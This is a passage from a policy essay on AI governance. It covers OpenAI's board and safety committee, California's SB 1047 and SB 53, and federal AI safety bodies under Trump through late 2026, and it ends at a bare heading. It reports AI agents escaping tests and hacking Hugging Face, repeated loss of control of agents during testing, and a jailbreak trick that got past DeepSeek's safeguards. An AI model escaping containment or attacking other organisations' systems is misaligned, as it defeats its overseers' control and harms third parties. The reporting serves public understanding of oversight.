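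Accelerationists liked the outcome, but their explanation of it undermines Khosla's fear that the board would hold back progress. If the directors had held firm, most of the staff would probably have moved to Microsoft and continued their work there, with no nonprofit above them. The board was therefore poorly placed either to slow progress or to protect humanity from it. In their letter, staff accused the directors of having said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That view was defensible under the Charter, since investors had agreed to risk everything for the mission. But closing OpenAI would have served the mission only if its researchers had then worked somewhere safer.

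The five days between Altman's dismissal and return gave both sides a reason to distrust company boards. Khosla had wanted less interference from people like Toner and McCauley. The two wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments should regulate them.

### The safety teams and the new committee

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control superintelligence. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received its promised share of computing power. In October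 OpenAI closed another team, which had advised on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI.

Later that May, the board created a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was at first a member, so he helped oversee himself. He left in September 2024, when the board made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority to delay releases.

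The committee's position then depended on a larger argument about the nonprofit. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published in December 2024, OpenAI said that investors at the scale it needed wanted conventional shares. It planned to let the company run itself while the nonprofit pursued charitable work. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* objected that the plan would weaken the legally enforceable duty the founders had given OpenAI to favour the public over investors. In May 2025, OpenAI changed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025).

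The restructuring took effect that October, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office says the state won concessions to ensure OpenAI would put safety first. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' profits. The safety committee can also require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

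In some ways this committee is stronger than the board of 2023. It can block a model without dismissing anyone, so it is less likely to set off a revolt, and two state governments have an interest in its independence. But it is much less separate from the business. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Kolter is the main exception, and attends its meetings without a vote.

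The Foundation also received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose $13 billion on paper. The old nonprofit had a financial interest too, since it was due everything above the investors' caps, but that payout was a distant prospect. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents the stake as an advantage because it gives the Foundation great resources before very capable AI arrives. The stake does provide those resources, but it also gives the people who may have to stop a release a financial reason to let it proceed.

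Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates a 15 percent risk that people will irreversibly lose control of AI within three years, and says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable. His appointment would be hard to explain if accelerationists had taken over OpenAI in 2023.

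The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. This is its clearest power, but it covers only part of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were experimental ones that OpenAI was testing, and Christiano's main fear is of AI that speeds up research inside the laboratory. A veto over releases comes too late for either. The committee also oversees internal safety practices, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says only that an internal advisory group may review the company's safety decisions, with the committee overseeing the process. OpenAI did pause some training and hold back a model that year, which shows that its leaders will sometimes accept a delay, but not that the committee forced one.

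David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he wants AI laboratories to run like nuclear power stations, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

In November California sued both the company and the Foundation, a year after approving their new structure. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied, in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face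 Hack* (2026), that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major laboratory has found. He may be right about the other laboratories, but because the state also sued the Foundation, OpenAI's own safety body may have to defend its work in court.

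## The campaign against California's SB 1047

California's legislature was already working on an AI bill when Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley called for governments to regulate AI companies in May 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047 that February. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he called it a "commonsense measure" that would turn the large AI companies' existing commitments into law. Investors and start-up founders campaigned hard against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. But he didn't adopt most of their arguments, and by late 2026 he was promoting several of the measures he had rejected.

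### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new AI model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by computer chips) and the computing alone cost more than $100 million at market prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (adapted it with further training) took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million of computing.

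The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could promptly shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and couldn't release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

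To hold a developer liable for harm someone did with its model, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties under the bill, many of which required only "reasonable care". If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for later violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders.

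Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, describes a new state entity that would "oversee the development of these models". This entity, the Frontier Model Division, would have received developers' safety certifications, issued guidance and charged fees to fund its work. Legislators removed it in August but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose main job was to approve the state's guidance and its regulations on audits and computing thresholds. The board could not license a developer or block a release.

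The August amendments also weakened the penalties. Under earlier versions, developers had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general could seek fines for violations that hadn't hurt anyone. The final bill contained only civil penalties and limited the largest ones to cases of harm or imminent danger. It required developers to take reasonable care rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

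### One company above the threshold and one below

Suppose Company A trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations when that much computing costs $105 million. A year later prices have fallen, and Company B trains an identical model for $95 million. Under the bill, Company A would have had to write a safety plan, pay an auditor and report incidents. If it violated a duty and someone was hurt, it could have owed $10.5 million for the first violation and $31.5 million for each later one. None of these duties or penalties would have applied to Company B, although its model was just as dangerous.

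The cost threshold therefore made the bill somewhat arbitrary, but also very unlikely to apply to an ordinary start-up. A start-up with $5 million to spend could not have trained a covered model, and could have fine-tuned one without becoming its developer. From 2027, officials could have changed the threshold for computing operations but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen with inflation.

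### Three claims against the bill

Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led much of the opposition. Its partners attacked the bill in podcasts and letters, and it backed a website that helped visitors send objections to legislators. In June, Garry Tan's Y Combinator organised a letter from more than a hundred founders. Some of the campaign's claims became less accurate after the August amendments.

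Opponents' claim that the bill would crush start-ups was wrong about direct costs for almost all of them. Even for Company A, a hypothetical compliance cost of $2 million a year would have added only about 2 percent to the cost of computing. Opponents had a better argument about the bill's indirect effects. Many start-ups build their products on models that larger companies publish for anyone to download and modify, so they would have suffered if the bill had discouraged those companies from publishing.

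The second claim, that the bill would end open models, was therefore the most important. Critics often said that no one could shut down a model after thousands of people had copied it. The final text didn't require developers to do that, since the shutdown duty applied only to copies they controlled. Meta's largest open model that summer was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bill would not have covered it.

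But the opponents had a reasonable concern about future models. A developer's safety plan had to cover what other people might do with modified copies, including removing the safeguards. The original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable precautions until someone had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. A company that publishes its model can't correct a mistake later, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. The bill would therefore have made publishing the largest models riskier for developers. It might also have stopped a company from publishing a model that could help build a biological weapon, which supporters would call the purpose of the law.

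The third claim was that developers could go to jail. Y Combinator warned in its letter that this could happen to people who merely failed to foresee how others would misuse their software. Even the June version of the bill, which had a perjury clause, didn't support this, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. The bill had no perjury clause after August, so anyone who still repeated the claim was describing an earlier version.

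### Opponents with other reasons, and supporters

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Andreessen's story about bootleggers implies that the largest companies would favour such a bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most capable models because they affect national security, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. The first argument was consistent with Sam Altman's request to the Senate for federal licensing the year before. The second was weaker, since Wiener said that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters.

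Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who helped make modern image recognition possible, worried about the bill's effect on universities and open research. Fortune (2024) reports that she thought it well-intended but harmful to American innovation. It also reports that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in the company, but academics who can't afford to train large models do have reason to want open ones.

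Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill. They thought it focused on hypothetical catastrophes, neglected harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and relied on safety standards nobody had yet written. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it too. None of these politicians wanted AI companies to go unregulated, and the objection that the bill targeted the wrong dangers is closer to the AI ethics camp's position than to the accelerationists'.

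Supporters thought companies would not keep voluntary promises under competition. OpenAI had reportedly failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and no outsider could force it to. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a statement by current and former employees of the leading AI companies, who warned of "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, also backed the bill.

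In July, Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division and less enforcement before harm occurred. After the legislature made many of these changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain and still found parts troubling or ambiguous. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

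### The veto

Newsom (2024) explained his veto in a message to the Senate on 29 September. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

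The accelerationists said the bill would restrain too many people, while Newsom objected for almost the opposite reason, that it left out models that might be dangerous. He shared their worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. But he wrote that he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

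Newsom's point about size was a good one. A modest model trained on virus genomes could be more dangerous than an enormous chatbot, and the bill's $100 million minimum would have prevented officials from covering it. But the obvious remedy was a broader bill. Mowshowitz did not believe at all that Newsom thought the bill was too narrow, and suspected a political calculation after heavy lobbying. Newsom's motives can't be checked, but the next AI safety law he signed somewhat supports this suspicion, because it also selects models by the computing used to train them.

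### What California passed instead

Newsom asked a group of experts led by Li and others to recommend a different approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener used their recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53 too. Anthropic endorsed the bill. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company preferred federal rules but thought AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

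SB 53 mainly makes companies disclose what they are doing about safety. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out its duties, which differ from those of SB 1047 as follows:

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
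| Safety plan | Required | Required only if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest civil penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

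SB 53 would cover both Company A and Company B, but neither would have to publish a safety plan unless its revenue passed $500 million. For a company just above that line, the maximum fine would be 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. SB 53 kept whistleblower protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify.

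In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which brought back outside audits in a voluntary form. Auditors can apply for a state credential by showing that they know how to assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). But if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and forbids them to review their own earlier work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*.

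### SB 53 in practice

Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). There is little public evidence on whether the law has made any model safer. Its clearest effect has been on other legislatures, since New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a critical first step and a way of producing evidence for later policy. One of its authors, Tino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's 2025 expert group and now works for Anthropic.

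In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The law requires reports mainly of incidents that involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required one when a model's unrequested behaviour, or a serious failure of the developer's controls, demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified.

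It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using unreasonably risky models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating these agents when they escaped. Its duties to secure a model and take other reasonable precautions would still have applied. California is now suing OpenAI under older laws. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) gives the grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition, with penalties of $2,500 per violation.

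OpenAI itself asked for a stronger SB 53 in August 2026. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to breach other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A year earlier, it had warned Newsom about fragmented regulation in a letter that didn't mention SB 53 by name, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) notes.

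There is also no sign that SB 53 drove AI companies away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is only a weak test of the predictions about SB 1047, which would have demanded much more than SB 53.

After the hacks, Newsom ordered a new review. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Wiener welcomed the order and noted that his 2024 framework was still guiding policy. Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November, and they go further than SB 1047 did. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the four experts want mandatory independent testing,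 incident reports within 48 hours, and power for state officials to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to act. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

The experts also suggest that officials might choose the auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have let each developer hire its own. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will invite them back.

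None of this is law yet, and legislators can't introduce new bills until 7 December. A shutdown order would also have the same limit as the duty in SB 1047. It could stop a model running on a company's own servers, but not copies that other people had downloaded or that the model had made elsewhere.

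## The Trump administration and federal AI safety bodies

President Trump spent 2025 removing federal restraints on AI and trying to stop the states from adding their own, while Governor Newsom went from vetoing SB 1047 to promoting several of its measures. In 2026 Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Trump's officials then asked companies to let them review new models before release, and briefly restricted two of Anthropic's models.

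### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

President Biden signed an order on AI in October 2023. It used a Korean War law on industrial production to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Developers did not need permission to release a model. California later adopted the same 10²⁶ threshold.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement directing officials to undo anything done under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI, and to write an action plan. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he later described Biden's order as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". That is an exaggeration, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released more capable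 models during the fifteen months it was in force.

Vice President Vance explained the new policy at a summit in Paris that February. He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that some safety concerns remained valid. Like Andreessen, he suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Unlike Mechanize's founders, who want AI to replace workers, he promised that it would not.

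The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Most of its more than 90 recommendations would speed up construction, remove rules or promote American exports. It also discouraged agencies from funding AI projects in states with burdensome AI laws. But it supported research into how AI systems work internally, called for laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and asked the government's testers to examine the most capable models for national security risks. That last request gave a federal safety body more work, which suggests the administration did not oppose such bodies entirely.

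### The institute under a new name

Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It then worked with its British counterpart to examine new versions of the companies' models before release. Its first director left in February 2025, and in June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

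| | Before June 2025 | After June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | AI safety broadly, including harm to the public and to individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Work abroad | Agreeing on tests with other countries' institutes | Opposing foreign rules that burden American companies, and examining foreign models |
| Pre-release tests | Voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary, later with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well |
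| Annual budget | $10 million | $10 million |

The budget figures come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, which reports the same amount for three fiscal years in a row. Transformer reports that a government loan brought CAISI's total for 2026 to about $15 million, and that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Transformer also found that CAISI's testers were doing much the same research as under Biden. Paul Christiano, who joined in 2024, was still leading CAISI's safety work in July 2026, before he moved to OpenAI's board.

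The clearest change was in the models the centre wrote about. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The comparison was useful safety research, and it also helped American companies sell their products.

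The administration redirected the institute in 2025 without dismantling it, but did more damage in 2026. In April the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

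Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this arrangement could bring the centre influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry. That fear is hard to dismiss because the findings are no longer published, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the government does.

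### The Department of Government Efficiency

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, on the day he revoked Biden's order. Elon Musk led it until May 2025. Its main purpose was to cut spending and staff across the government. In February 2025, there were reports that NIST would dismiss about 500 recent hires, including many of the institute's, but it dismissed far fewer.

DOGE also used AI to decide what to cut. ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool misread some contracts worth thousands of dollars as worth $34 million. The Washington Post described another tool, meant to help eliminate about half of roughly 200,000 federal regulations.

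Most of those who link DOGE to accelerationism are critics. They compared it with Curtis Yarvin's old proposal to "retire all government employees". Andreessen, who calls himself an accelerationist, reportedly helped to recruit its staff. Musk and his team said they were cutting waste and debt. Politicians have tried to shrink the civil service for generations without any theory of technology, so the resemblance to Yarvin's proposal alone is weak evidence of influence.

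### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was optimistic about AI but also deeply afraid of it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was applying Andreessen's argument about bootleggers to a specific company.

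Dario Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that Anthropic had praised the Action Plan, worked for the Defense Department and preferred a single federal standard to separate state ones. He also said that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller developers and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

Amodei has the better argument on California's law, because SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and a few other large developers, not on start-ups. Sacks would have a stronger case if he focused on chips. Anthropic has lobbied for tight limits on selling advanced chips to China, and those limits hold back its Chinese competitors. The limits may still be good policy, and Anthropic gave up some revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies.

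Sacks also had financial interests in AI. The New York Times counted more than 400 investments with ties to AI that he kept while in government, though he denied any conflict of interest. He has since left his post, but according to Transformer he was still influencing decisions about AI models in mid-2026.

### The attempt to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

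Opposition to pre-emption was less complete than the vote suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a weaker version of the ban with Ted Cruz, its main champion, but abandoned it because she thought it would still endanger laws protecting children and musicians. After that the ban was certain to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Many senators wanted a national standard but disliked a ban that came without federal rules.

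Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. His aim was a "minimally burdensome national policy framework", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). A president can't cancel a state law, so the order relied on putting pressure on states. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. Commerce could also withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with such laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal pre-emption.

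The order had little effect at first. By May 2026 the task force existed but Commerce's list was stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, and states were still passing laws.

The companies' case for pre-emption is reasonable. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for all of them. But this argument only supports replacing state rules with a federal one, and the administration had no federal safety rule to offer. Pre-emption is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's praise of variety, since fifty states trying different laws would produce the kind of experiment he recommends for industry.

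### Whether oversight would hand victory to China

Officials defended all of these measures by citing competition with China. Cruz said in 2025 that America should beat China by innovating faster and should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that it works only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers substantially, and being first without safeguards leaves the country safer.

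He denies all three. On the first, he cites a finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, because AI techniques spread quickly. But a shrinking gap can support either side. If leads vanish in months, giving up safety to gain one looks foolish, but a small delay is also enough to lose the lead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more serious case for staying ahead in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, so the lead has to last only until someone builds it. He also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, can stop for six months when its systems become dangerous. This is a good answer to Abiri's first point, but it gives much less support to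 deregulation. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to impose far stricter security on the laboratories, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model, and eventually to take charge of the work.

How much a rule threatens America's lead over China depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose the lead is seven months, and a rule makes each finished model wait 30 days for testing while its developer starts on the next one. Each American model reaches the public a month later, but the delays don't accumulate, so the lead in released models falls to six months and stays there. If a rule instead slowed all research by 10 percent, American developers would do only 54 months' worth of work in five years, and the lead would shrink to one month. The argument about China is therefore strong against the research slowdown but weak against the testing delay.

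On his second point, Abiri goes too far when he suggests that regulation often speeds up innovation. His main examples are environmental rules, and a review of the evidence that he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That casts doubt on claims of crippling costs, but it doesn't show that AI safety rules would pay for themselves.

China's own conduct is better evidence. Abiri says that in 2023 Beijing dropped a draft requirement that companies get a licence before offering chatbots, apparently to help its industry, but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content rules. So the Chinese government is also under pressure from the race, yet it still demands more of its developers before release than Washington does. On the third point, Abiri argues that a race would spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons to everyone,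 including the country that won. Nobody can confirm that by experiment, but a country's lead over China wouldn't protect it from its own systems if they escaped control.

The administration has not always put the American lead over China first. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues, reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Supporters of the sales say they keep China dependent on American technology. That may be right, but officials can't easily argue that a month of safety testing would endanger the lead while they approve the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China.

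### Mythos and government by discretion

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would give its new Mythos model only to selected partners, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve urgently summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, compared a possible government review of new models to drug approval, much as Gary Marcus had three years earlier.

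Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May with technology executives watching, but he called it off. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* quotes his reason: "we're leading China, we're leading everybody". He signed on 2 June without a ceremony. The order lets companies give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the earlier version allowed 90 days. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a leaked draft from May. Both could be right, since changing 90 days to 30 would barely alter the text.

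Scientific American's headline called the order a drastic shift in the administration's stance, and it was a change for officials who had spent a year mocking such concerns. Legally, however, the order created much less than Biden's had. Participation is voluntary, and Trump included a provision that bars using the order to create mandatory licensing. The White House said in a post quoted by CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

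The order also gave officials considerable discretion. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify, and agencies help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, approved of the voluntary approach but feared that a government could use these powers against companies it was in dispute with. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued.

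Later events partly supported Londoño's worry. In June the Commerce Department temporarily put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and Mythos went offline. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer describes the Anthropic decision as the result of a struggle for influence among Sacks, Bessent, the president's chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. The government's own testers had examined Mythos days before it went offline, but their results seem to have made little difference.

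This was a much stronger restraint than anything in the order. It may have been justified, since Mythos was plainly dangerous in the wrong hands. However, a company can prepare for a published test but not for an argument among the president's advisers. The public also can't tell whether officials acted because of the risk or because of their quarrel with Anthropic.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

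Trump rejected new guardrails in September, after AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests and Amodei had called for pacing AI development. According to Axios, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Defense Department offered "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a post that month, Texas Public Radio reported.

On 29 September Trump hosted six companies to sign the voluntary White House accord, which he called "tremendous self-policing". The companies' promises are close to what SB 1047 would have required of large developers, but there are no penalties for breaking them, and by November the administration had not said how it would check on them.

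The same day, Trump ordered officials to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the testing centre now has its third name, CAISSI. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) notes that the order changed the vocabulary without creating a new technical category.

On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. It will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office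 and used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

The Force coordinates other agencies, so it isn't yet a safety body in the way the testing centre is. Clayton's stated priority is speed. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that he told The Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." Still, an intelligence chief who has run a financial regulator would be an odd choice for a president who wanted no oversight at all.

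### Congress in December 2026

Members of both parties wanted to do more for the testing centre than the president had done. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish it in law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would need closer to $100 million, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it needed more.

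Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had also drafted a much larger bill that month. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, though states could still regulate its use. Unlike the 2025 ban, the bill offered safety requirements in return. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo an independent audit every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Most Democrats found the pre-emption too broad, and the draft stalled.

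The November elections changed the bargaining. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require audits when companies use AI to help build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Meanwhile, Congress was considering stricter limits on chip sales to China as part of the annual defence bill.

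None of these safety proposals was law. The new majorities take office in January, and Trump can still veto any bill they pass. If every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

### Whether the policy is accelerationist

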